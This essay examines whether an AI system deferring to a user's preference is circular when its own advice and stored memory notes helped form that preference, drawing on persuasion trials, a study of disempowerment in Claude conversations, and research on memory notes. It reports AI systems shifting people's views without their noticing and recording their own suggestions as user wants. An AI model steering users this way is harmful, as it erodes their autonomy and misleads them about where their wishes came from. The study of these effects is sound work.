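# Deferring to user preferences that an AI assistant itself helped form

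## What is circular about deferring to a want the assistant helped create?

Developers mostly build AI assistants to defer to users, which means the assistant treats what the user wants as settling what it should do and does not judge the want itself. Deference is meant to keep the user in charge, but it is less clear that it does so when the want came partly from the assistant.

Mara, an invented user, is a salaried copywriter at an insurance company. In March she starts asking an assistant about a project that bores her, a manager who rewrites everything, and whether to ask for a raise. The assistant recommends freelancing. Its memory, the stored notes and past conversations it uses to tailor later answers, gains the entry "values independence". From then on the assistant brings up freelancing when she asks about other things, such as pension contributions or an evening course. By September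 Mara is telling friends that independence matters more to her than a steady salary. In October she asks the assistant to draft her resignation letter.

If the assistant writes the letter because Mara wants it, it is partly deferring to itself, because its own answers helped produce that want. This is true even if the assistant didn't lie, had no hidden motive and gave good advice.

A preference, or want, is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether she states it, shows it in a choice or has a system record it for her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law*, pointed out that if a preference is just a choice, it cannot explain the choice, and if it is a mental state behind the choice, someone has to pick it out from a person's whims, drives, aspirations and judgements. Mara's preference took these three forms at different times,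 with "values independence" recorded in a database before she ever said it.

### Why defer at all?

One reason to defer is respect for the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes the Kantian view that denying an adult the right to make her own decisions, however mistaken they look, treats her as a means to her own good. John Stuart Mill thought a man's way of laying out his life was best "because it is his own mode". Both views depend on the decision being the person's own, which is in doubt in Mara's case. But neither requires her to think alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that anyone who acts has to treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even if that judgement is only that she should take somebody else's advice.

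Another reason to defer is that the user knows more about her own life. Mara knows her savings, her health and how she feels on Sunday evenings, while the assistant knows only what she has typed. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, traces this defence of free choice to Mill and Friedrich Hayek. AI weakens it somewhat. *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute reply to Sunstein, describes the worry that a system could know more than the chooser about her biases, the gaps in her information and even what she will want next year. The defence is also weaker in Mara's case because she learned part of what she believes about freelance life from the assistant.

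Deference also protects people from paternalism. On the encyclopedia's analysis, someone acts paternalistically when he interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he believes it will be good for her. If the assistant stalls over the letter because Mara might regret quitting, it acts without her consent and for her good. Whether it interferes with her liberty is less clear, since she can write a resignation letter herself in five minutes. An assistant that also ran her calendar and answered her mail could interfere much more.

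Paternalism threatens autonomy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own and do not come from manipulative or distorting outside forces. Many users seem to have something like this in mind when they talk about AI. In the survey behind *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence them, and many of them wanted it to leave the decision to the human. An assistant that defers to a user's preference in October does not fully meet that demand if it helped form the preference in March.

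### The argument, premise by premise

The circularity argument runs like this:

1. What justifies deferring to a user is that deference lets the user's own will, and not the assistant's output, decide what happens.
2. Mara's want to resign is partly the product of what the assistant told her and stored about her.
3. If a want is partly the product of an assistant's earlier output, then acting on the want lets that output partly decide what happens.
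4. So when the assistant defers to Mara, its own earlier output partly decides what happens.
5. So the justification in premise 1 covers Mara's request only in part.

Economists have debated an older version of this problem. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that nobody can defend production as satisfying wants if the production creates those wants. He compared anyone who does so to an onlooker applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. Galbraith accepted that there could be an admirable case for satisfying wants with frivolous or even immoral origins. He objected only when the process that satisfies the wants also creates them. Likewise, if a novel or an uncle had given Mara the idea of freelancing, the assistant could draft the letter without circularity. Her case is circular because the same system made the suggestion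 and then carries it out.

Hayek's 1961 reply, which appears in the Mises Institute's *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025), is that almost every want comes from outside, with the probable exceptions of food, shelter and sex. He pointed out that his own taste for Jane Austen was not original with him and that schools try to give children a taste for poetry. He thought it would be absurd to call those tastes worthless for that reason. Hayek also distinguished influencing a want from determining it. A producer's advertising influences what people want, but so do rival producers and the example of other consumers. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

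That concession matters more for assistants than it did for soap. Hayek relied on rival producers and neighbours to keep any one producer from determining what people want. Mara's conversations include neither, only one source that advises her in private and adjusts to what she says. She still has friends and a bank balance, so the assistant seems to influence her wants, and "determine" is probably too strong a word. But it comes closer to determining them than a soap producer did in 1961.

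One reply is to reject premise 1 and hold that deference never rested on the user's will alone. Mara still knows her own finances better than the assistant does, wherever she got the idea of quitting. The case against paternalism also still applies, and is arguably stronger, because a system that helped form a want is an odd choice to judge it. On this reply, the conclusion is true but removes only one of several reasons to write the letter.

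Anyone who rejects premise 2 is making a factual claim that Mara would have wanted to leave even without the assistant's influence.

Hayek's point bears on premise 3, because causing a want is different from making the decision that the want leads to. Mara had from March to October to weigh the idea and make it her own. It would not be enough to reply that she decides because she can read the draft and decline to send it, since a person can have a veto over a course that somebody else has set. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how earlier turns steer later ones in conversations with language models, argues that keeping the final choice over something an AI has produced does not by itself establish control over the action.

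The assistant can also accept every step of the argument and still write the letter. If it refuses, or starts arguing for the salaried job, its present output determines what happens, and more directly than its old advice did. So the argument doesn't support refusal on its own. At most, it supports some extra checking before the assistant acts.

### Does it matter where a want came from?

Whether premise 3 holds depends heavily on what makes a want someone's own, and philosophers divide over this.

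The encyclopedia's entry on personal autonomy describes a coherentist view. Applied to Mara, it implies that she governs herself if her motive fits with the rest of her present outlook, meaning her considered judgements, her plans and what she cares about. On this view, it doesn't matter how she came by that outlook. Even if an assistant had supplied every piece of it, the want would still be hers as long as she stands behind it now.

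On the historical view, autonomy depends on how the attitude arose. Under one test, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, a desire fails if the person would reject it after reflecting on how it arose. Mara's want would fail if she reread seven months of conversations and felt that someone had steered her. But if she approved of the want instead, the assistant might have influenced that approval too.

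Neither view fully supports the circularity argument. A coherentist rejects premise 3 outright. A defender of the historical view accepts or rejects it depending on how the want formed, and so needs to know what the assistant did.

### What the assistant can change, and by what route

The influence can reach Mara within one conversation, through memory, or through repeated advice, and each route leaves a different trace.

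Within one conversation, the assistant's influence lies in how it words an answer and which options it offers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Kahneman and Tversky's classic finding that people favour a medical treatment when they hear about survival rather than mortality, although the probabilities are identical. An assistant can tell Mara that freelancing gives her control over her hours, or that nobody will pay her when she is ill. Both are true. If she suspects the framing, she can at least reread the answer.

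Memory carries an inference from one conversation into the next, often without the user seeing it. Mara can delete the entry if she finds it, but by September she is saying the same thing herself, and deleting the entry would not change that.

Repeated advice can shape what a user wants even if the assistant keeps no notes. An assistant that slightly favours self-employment could recommend it each time she complained about her manager, without any single message looking like pressure. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, describes a related process in which a system gradually takes over functions that belonged to the user. Each handover is small, but together they transfer agency to the system. Because the user may be entirely satisfied with the result, the paper judges autonomy by whether she really had alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and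 whether she could have disagreed. It does not count surface consent as evidence of autonomy.

Apart from the route, cases also differ in what the assistant changes in Mara. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into four layers (short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity, and values), but a coarser division is enough for her case. The assistant might change a belief about means, for example by telling her that freelance copywriters earn about the same as she does when she thought they earned half her salary. It might change the strength of a want she already had, so that a once-mild liking for working alone now outweighs a pension. Or it might change a basic value, so that she comes to care about independence for its own sake.

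The changed belief is the easiest case because it can be checked against something other than the assistant, in this case what freelance copywriters earn. If the figure was right, Mara changed her mind because of a fact that the assistant only passed on. If it was wrong, the assistant can correct it and ask whether she still wants the letter. Correcting it hardly counts as interference and doesn't require anyone to judge her goals. The literature on paternalism draws a similar line between weak paternalists, who interfere only with mistakes about means, and strong paternalists, who interfere with ends as well.

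*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) draws much the same distinction from a machine learning perspective. When preferences change because people learn, a system can aim at what the person would want if she were better informed. This method fails when her values themselves change through drift, a deliberate choice to live differently, or adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment. The new preference is then no more informed than the old one, so the system cannot use better information to choose between them.

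Changes in how strongly someone wants something don't fit clearly into either category. According to research that Kanwal and Tran summarise, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If Mara takes one small freelance job at the assistant's suggestion, the job itself may strengthen the want, and it would be very hard to tell how much of the increase to attribute to the assistant.

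The easy case also includes beliefs like "You value independence," which looks like a factual belief about Mara rather than about wages, but can become true because she heard it. If that happened, checking it against the facts in September would confirm it but show nothing about what she was like in March.

### Influence compared with what?

To say that the assistant influenced Mara is to compare how her preferences developed with a baseline, which is how they would have developed without the assistant. A preference is assistant-shaped if she would not have it, or would hold it less strongly, had the assistant acted differently.

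Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal version. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which covers beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and π for the policy the system follows. Each policy makes some courses of θ over time more probable and others less. The baseline is the spread of probabilities under an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The system influences the person if

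P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop).

The definition covers both good and bad influence. A tutor who gives a pupil a taste for algebra meets it, and Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build teaching or therapy software. Calling a want assistant-shaped therefore doesn't imply that the assistant did anything wrong. It leaves open the question, which *The Intercepted Self* (2025) takes from Ashton and Franklin, of whether an assistant should try to preserve people's existing preferences or encourage legitimate changes to them, and what would make a change legitimate.

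The definition is also about probabilities, so meeting it doesn't show that the assistant caused Mara's want in particular. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that 30 in 100 people in her position would come to want to resign within the year without the assistant, and 60 in 100 do with it. The assistant clearly influences people. But if it talks nobody out of wanting to resign, half of those 60 would have wanted to anyway, and nothing in Mara's chat history shows which half she is in. Even if she would have wanted to resign without the assistant, it may have made the want stronger.

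Choosing the baseline takes some judgement too. An assistant that does nothing when Mara asks about her manager is broken, and she would ask someone else. Her sister might also have suggested freelancing. We could get different answers about how much influence the assistant had if we compared it with no assistant or with one that listed freelancing beside four other options. Carroll and colleagues accept that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, and think designers should be more careful about influence where it is especially hard to define.

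Sunstein found a worse version of the problem in law. The law always has to assign initial ownership, and people tend to value an entitlement more once the law has given it to them. Policy makers therefore cannot just find out what people prefer and supply it, because the law has already influenced those preferences and nobody can identify what people would prefer without any law. Mara's case is less severe because she had a working life before she had the assistant. But she may have had no settled view about freelancing in February, in which case the assistant helped form a new preference rather than replace an old one. Either way, nobody can observe what she would have preferred without the assistant. Experimenters can estimate an average baseline by giving some people the assistant and withholding it from otherwise similar people.

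## How much do assistants change what people want?

A researcher who interviewed Mara in March and again in October would find that she first wanted a raise and later wanted to leave. That large change alone isn't evidence that the assistant influenced her. Her manager kept rewriting her copy all summer, her friends had opinions, and people who ask a chatbot about a dull job may already be close to quitting. To attribute any of the change to the assistant, the researcher needs to know what happened to similar people who didn't have it.

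In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, 2,302 UK adults talked with OpenAI's model GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most of them discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and two to three weeks later, 75.6% of these people reported that they had followed the chatbot's advice. A control group talked about hobbies instead. The chatbot gave them suggestions too, and 59.5% reported following its advice, a difference of about 16 percentage points.

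Even those 16 points don't measure a change in what people wanted. Suppose the chatbot tells Mara to update her CV, which she already planned to do that weekend. She would truthfully report that she followed the advice. To find out whether the advice made a difference, we would need to know how many people with the same problem updated their CVs without hearing the suggestion. Luettgau and colleagues compared how often people followed the advice they were given, not how often people did the same thing with and without the advice.

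### What the control group has to look like

First, people must be assigned to groups at random, so that restless people don't all end up in the group with the assistant. Both groups must also answer the same questions at the same times, because people's answers drift and answering a questionnaire can itself make them think. The difference between the group averages then estimates influence as Carroll and colleagues defined it, at least for what the questionnaire measures.

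The groups should then differ only in the factor being tested, which varies between experiments. If the control group chats with an AI about a neutral topic, the experiment measures the effect of the argument but not any effect of talking to an AI at all. If the control group uses the same assistant with its memory switched off, the experiment measures the effect of memory. For Mara's case, the natural comparisons are with no assistant, or with one that lists freelancing beside four other options. Few experiments have made either comparison over any length of time.

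Logs of real conversations cannot show by themselves how much assistants change what people want. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) notes that, for shopping, counting how often advice and decisions appear in people's chats addresses a different question from comparing groups assigned by an experimenter.

### Writing with an assistant that leans one way

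Some of the earlier evidence comes from autocomplete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue for one side. According to 500 independent judges, this changed the posts, as expected when software supplies some of the words. A survey straight afterwards found that the writers' own opinions had also shifted.

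*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two follow-up experiments, on 2,582 people in total. Attitudes again moved towards the position that the autocomplete favoured. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, participants were unaware of the shift, and explaining the bias to them made no difference, whether the researchers did so before or after the task. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, because such warnings can protect people against misinformation.

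Both papers measured attitudes on public questions just after the writing task, so they don't show how long the change lasts. But their results suggest that drafting Mara's resignation letter could also affect what she wants. If the assistant writes a sentence about how much she has come to value her independence, and she edits and signs it, this may strengthen the preference that the assistant was supposed to follow.

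Of the experiments of this kind, the one in *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to a career choice. Students wrote essays recommending an occupation for somebody else. When they used a gender-biased model, 71.4% of the essays recommended a job that fitted the person's gender stereotype, compared with 45% in the control group and 39% with a neutral model. The students always wrote the final text themselves. Even the neutral model seems to have had a bias, since essays from that group recommended a stereotypically male occupation for about 60% of both men and women. The experiment measured advice to another person, though, and the students' own career plans may not have changed at all.

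### Political persuasion, and how fast it fades

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. One version of GPT-4o left people 11.8 points closer to its position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

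A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. A second set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, and used a non-political chat with ChatGPT as the control. The researchers later contacted all participants again. Among those who rated their attitudes a second time, 5 to 10 months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

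So about 14% of the AI's effect remained. This is the longest follow-up of conversational AI persuasion so far, and it is good evidence that a single conversation can have a lasting effect, though most of the change fades. We can't tell from the average how the remaining effect was distributed. An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved by about two points, or that one person in twenty moved by 38 and the rest went back to where they started. The difference would matter a great deal for Mara.

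The experiments also suggest that the AI persuades people by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to the speed and message length of a human, it made about 12 and lost its advantage over the best debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had. Participants largely failed to spot the errors during the conversation, so the earlier example of a changed belief about freelance wages may be harder than it looked, even though somebody can check that belief against the facts.

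Policy attitudes also differ from wants. A person can agree 12 points more strongly with an immigration policy without wanting anything different for her own life. Two experiments measured values, which are closer to wants.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) asked 200 adults to give advice on three dilemmas and to fill in a standard values questionnaire after each one. Before the second dilemma, some participants talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, introduced as a thinking partner. The control group read a fixed answer, compiled from the same three models' outputs, in the same interface. Those who talked with a model temporarily shifted their priorities towards more personal concerns, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. Since both groups got AI-generated material on the same dilemma, the difference between them comes from the conversation.

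*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot trying to persuade people made them either more lenient or more severe about several moral vignettes. The effect lasted at least two weeks and grew over that time, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found fading at one month and at ten. Persuasion may affect moral judgements about a story differently from policy opinions, or two weeks may be too early for the fading to show. One result over two weeks isn't enough to conclude that chatbots change values permanently.

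### When people act on it

A chatbot's effect on people's attitudes is a poor guide to its effect on their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with an AI chat on a neutral topic. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour, and the two effects were uncorrelated across the experiment's conditions. The attitude experiments therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how many people would resign from their jobs.

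Talking with an AI also had a large effect on donations that didn't last. In one of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and could no longer detect an effect.

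An assistant told to promote particular products can change what shoppers choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. With a search engine that ranked those titles higher, 22.4% of people picked one. With a chatbot that showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not reliably different from search. When the researchers told the chatbot to push the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance lowered this to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance.

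The comparison is well designed because the middle group separates the effect of a chat window from the effect of persuasion. Nearly all of the effect came from persuasion. Fewer than one in four people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias.

Most participants cared little about the book they chose. Afterwards, they could swap it for one dollar, and more than 60% did in every group, whether or not a chatbot had pushed the book. Salvi and colleagues point out that the persuaded participants valued their choice no less than the others did. Most of those who kept the book also still kept it after learning about the sponsorship. But the experiment shows that a chatbot can steer people between options they hardly care about, which fits the older finding that weak and uncertain preferences are the easiest to move. It does not show whether a chatbot could change a strong preference,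 such as somebody's attachment to a pension.

### Personal advice, once and repeatedly

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues is the closest of the large experiments to Mara's situation because some participants talked about their careers. Of those, 64.8% reported following the advice, compared with 73% of those who asked about health. People weren't noticeably more careful when the stakes were higher. Another language model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and people still reported following more than 60% of the high-stakes advice.

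Participants were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that they only did what they had planned anyway, because advice that merely repeated their plans would not have surprised them much. However, the finding is a correlation, and participants rated for themselves how surprising the advice was.

Following the advice did not measurably improve people's well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, and at the follow-up two or three weeks later the groups did not differ. That is a short time for a career change to make someone better off, so the result doesn't show that the advice was bad, but it also provides no evidence that the chatbot was helping people find out what suited them. The trial also relies entirely on self-report, and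 participants who want to please the researchers may remember following more advice than they did.

All of this followed a single conversation, whereas Mara had seven months of conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice every day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, a second group's had a profile from a survey, and the control group's started afresh each day. In all three groups, people's reported willingness to take the advice rose from session to session. They also rated the chatbot as increasingly competent and useful, and felt closer to it.

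People in the trial became more open to an assistant's advice over five days. Repeated exposure may have caused this, but the trial can't confirm it, because every group talked to an AI and none spent those days talking to a friend or to nobody. The trial can show how much the chatbot's memory added, and on most measures it had no detectable effect. In one exploratory test, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions.

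Participants in that comparison were randomly assigned, but on the first day the memory group was less willing to take advice than the control group, even though the chatbot had nothing yet to remember. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this was because the chatbots in both personalised groups had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers. The memory group therefore differed from the control group in both memory and instructions, and part of any difference between their results may come from the instructions.

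In other trials, too, knowing the user added little. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalised arguments were less than half a point more persuasive on average. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the chatbot people's personal details raised advice-following from 73.6% to 77.7%. If this holds for long-term use, the entry "values independence" did little to make each message to Mara more convincing. It may have had more effect by leading the assistant to bring up freelancing when she had asked about pension contributions. But the personal details in these trials came from a few questionnaires or a few days of chat, and an assistant in daily use may have years of material.

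*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a longer experiment in which people used an AI daily for a month, though the preference it tracked was the wish to keep confiding in an AI.

### What turns up in real conversations

Participants in experiments discuss what the researcher assigns. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they bring their own problems. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts in ways that don't match her values.

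To protect privacy, the researchers used Claude models instead of reading the conversations themselves. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe" on three scales, one for each kind of disempowerment. Software then grouped and summarised similar cases. When the researchers compared the larger model's grades with human ones, over 95% were within one level of each other. With only four levels, that is a fairly easy test to pass, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

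Two of the scales are relevant to Mara. One covers moral verdicts, where the user asks the assistant to make a value judgement for her, such as whether she is a good person. By Anthropic's figures, about 1 conversation in 210 was moderate on this scale and 1 in 2,100 was severe. Most commonly, the assistant judged somebody's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". The other scale covers value-laden actions that the user hands over to the assistant. About 1 conversation in 113 was moderate on this scale and 1 in 6,000 was severe. The most common pattern was complete scripting, in which the assistant wrote the whole message to a partner or relative, or the whole plan for a career move, and the user seemed to use it unchanged.

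Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% were moderate or severe on at least one scale. For education and career they were below 1%.

These rates measure only potential, because the researchers counted conversations that could displace someone's values and say they usually couldn't see what those values were. A user who decided weeks ago to leave her boyfriend, and only wants help with the wording, would count towards the scripting figure even though the assistant hadn't influenced her. The researchers also looked for signs that displacement had happened, such as a user coming back to say she regretted a message she had sent. They found such signs for actions in 0.018% of conversations, and found none for value judgements. The lack of signs for value judgements isn't very reassuring, because someone whose values have shifted has no particular reason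 to come back and report it.

The study would probably have missed Mara's case because it graded each conversation separately. Each of hers contains only something small, such as a complaint about a manager, a suggestion about freelancing, or a question about pensions with a remark about self-employment at the end. Her drift is visible only across seven months of conversations, and privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts.

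The same limit affects the study's most interesting observation, that users asked for verdicts and scripts and rarely pushed back. Anthropic concludes that people were ceding their judgement voluntarily and that Claude was not pushing them in any direction. That looks right within one conversation, but a single transcript can't show whether the user had the habit of asking before using AI assistants or picked it up over many earlier chats.

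To track the trend over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps those for longer. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, when new Claude models came out. However, the increase was gradual overall, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. Users may have grown more willing to discuss private matters. The models may also have made fewer plain mistakes, which would have reduced complaints about them and left personal conversations as a bigger share of the feedback. Without a control group, this before-and-after comparison can't establish whether Claude's behaviour was responsible.

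Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average rated conversation, on all three scales. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. This drop partly reflects how those cases were identified, since one of the signs was that the user expressed regret. Users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still gave high ratings.

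A high rating doesn't show that the assistant changed what anyone wanted, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. But it does show that users can't be counted on to notice this kind of conversation and mark it down.

### What nobody has measured

No study has shown how much an assistant contributes to a person's settled preferences months later. The ten-month follow-up covered a single political conversation. The trial of repeated advice lasted five days and had no group without AI, and the study of real use had no control group at all.

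It is unclear whether these results would overstate or understate the assistant's effect on Mara. The effect of a single conversation about freelancing might fade, as it did with the political conversations. But her assistant kept bringing the subject up, and nobody knows whether repeated suggestions build on each other, only restore what has faded, or start to annoy people. Most of the persuasion experiments also used models instructed to persuade, which would overstate the effect of one conversation with an ordinary assistant. Fading is also less reassuring when a choice is hard to undo, since Mara's desire to freelance only has to last until she sends the letter.

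A trial would have to be much longer to answer the question. Researchers could recruit a few thousand people who are unhappy at work and ask them to rank four options: staying, asking for a raise, moving to another employer and going freelance. For six months, one group would use an assistant that tends to recommend freelancing, another would use one that presents all four options evenly, and a third would have no assistant for questions about work. Everyone would rank the options again at the end of the six months, and again several months after the first two groups stopped using their assistants, to check whether any new preference was settled or depended on the assistant's reminders.

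The third group would be the hardest to keep. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and over half of British adults report using AI every day, and people in the third group would have friends who pass on their assistants' suggestions. More people might drop out of one group than another. An ethics board might object to a trial that randomly encourages people to leave their jobs.

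## How does memory turn suggestions into recorded preferences?

In the trials, information about the user did little to make a chatbot more persuasive. But memory also turns things that came up in conversation into lasting facts about the user, so it can record an assistant's own suggestion as something the user wants.

### From a conversation to a note and back

Suppose Mara complains one evening in March that her manager has rewritten another brochure. The assistant suggests freelancing. She says it sounds lovely, then asks for help with an email.

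A language model now goes through the conversation and picks out whatever might be useful later. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT did this after individual messages and Claude did it at the end of a session. The model writes each item as a short sentence about the user, such as "User is interested in freelancing", and the software stores it. The next time Mara starts a conversation, the software pastes some or all of her notes into the model's instructions as plain text, alongside her question. If she asks about pension contributions, the model may add that self-employed people have to arrange their own pension. Mara answers that she has been thinking about going self-employed, which is true by now, partly because the assistant keeps mentioning it. The model then writes a new note, "User wants to freelance".

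Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, a test of personalised assistants, write this loop as two operations. The first takes the old notes Mᵢ₋₁ and the latest interactions Hᵢ and produces new notes:

Mᵢ = UPDATE(Mᵢ₋₁, Hᵢ)

The second, RETRIEVE(Mᵢ, q), selects the notes relevant to the current request q. In this set-up, an assistant with memory switched on can use only its notes, not the original interactions.

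A memory system can lose a preference's provenance, the record of where it came from, when it first turns a conversation into a note, because the note describes only the user. "The assistant suggested freelancing and she said it sounded lovely" would be a better record, but a system that collects facts about users has no obvious reason to keep the part about the assistant. The loss is hard to repair because the model that answers Mara in April has the note but not the March conversation. Old notes also feed into the next update, so "is interested in freelancing" can help to justify "wants to freelance".

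Any remaining record of where Mara's preferences came from can be lost if she switches to another assistant. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes an import tool that gives people a prompt to paste into their old AI app. The old app writes a summary of their preferences, which they paste into Gemini to be saved. Google describes these details as facts the user has shared with other apps. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a log holds less what a person said than "what a system decided you meant". If Mara imported her notes this way, Gemini would receive her old assistant's inference about her as text she had entered herself.

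### Notes from real ChatGPT accounts

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users who had requested their data under European data protection law and donated it. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries across 65 of the accounts.

Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember, save or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers looked for particular trigger words, so they may have missed some requests that were worded differently, but probably too few to change the result much.

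About half of the memory entries (52%) described the user's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded desires, which here include preferences, aspirations and goals. Desires therefore made up roughly 38% of all entries. One entry recorded that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

Dash and colleagues also checked whether the notes were faithful. On average, 84% of a note's words also appeared in the user's context, which included ChatGPT's own earlier notes as well as the user's messages. They conclude that most notes represent the conversations accurately. The overlap was 63% with the user's messages in the same conversation alone, and 47% with the single message that triggered the note. The overlap is lower partly because a shorter text contains fewer of any note's words by chance, but Dash and colleagues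 also think that earlier notes may influence later ones.

In a second, more reassuring check, GPT-4o compared each note with the user's context and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings were too low because ChatGPT had taken the information from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

The errors show how a note can go beyond the user's words. One person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, although the person might have been making a playlist for somebody else. Another user asked ChatGPT to change somebody's occupation to "something more interesting", ruling out a few options. ChatGPT then recorded the occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message didn't mention that job, so ChatGPT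 probably made it up and then recorded it as fact. The job may well have belonged to a fictional character, in which case the note did no harm, but in the same way ChatGPT could suggest a career to a user and then record it as the user's goal.

A note can accurately record a preference that the assistant helped form. In September, Mara might write that independence matters more to her than a steady salary. If the system stores "User values independence over a steady salary", the note would score near the top on all of these measures. They compare the note only with what she said, not with ChatGPT's side of the conversation, so they cannot detect whether she was repeating something ChatGPT had told her in April.

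The donated files include ChatGPT's replies, so researchers could look for the first appearance of each recorded desire and count how many first appeared in a reply. This would give only a rough estimate of how many recorded desires may have started as suggestions, since a user may have wanted something before ChatGPT suggested it.

### What models do with the notes

The notes can influence Mara only if a model uses them, and models tend to overuse such notes. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 1,700 questions about 20 people, with and without several kinds of memory system. It scored how well each model avoided bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing too readily, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered the scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 83 out of 100 without memory, 56 with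 a simple system that looked up past messages, and 40 with a more elaborate system that summarised the user.

Part of this drop is built into the test. A model with no information about a person can't mention her hobbies where they're irrelevant, and the models without memory scored close to 100 on that part. The results on repetition are more informative for Mara's case. When GPT-4o mini had notes, its answers to different questions about the same interest became more alike. An assistant with this tendency could easily mention freelancing in answers about pensions and evening courses. Hu and colleagues also found that memory systems returned notes even when none were relevant, and that models gave the notes more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. "Attention" here is a quantity inside the model, and a high value doesn't prove that the notes determined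 the answer.

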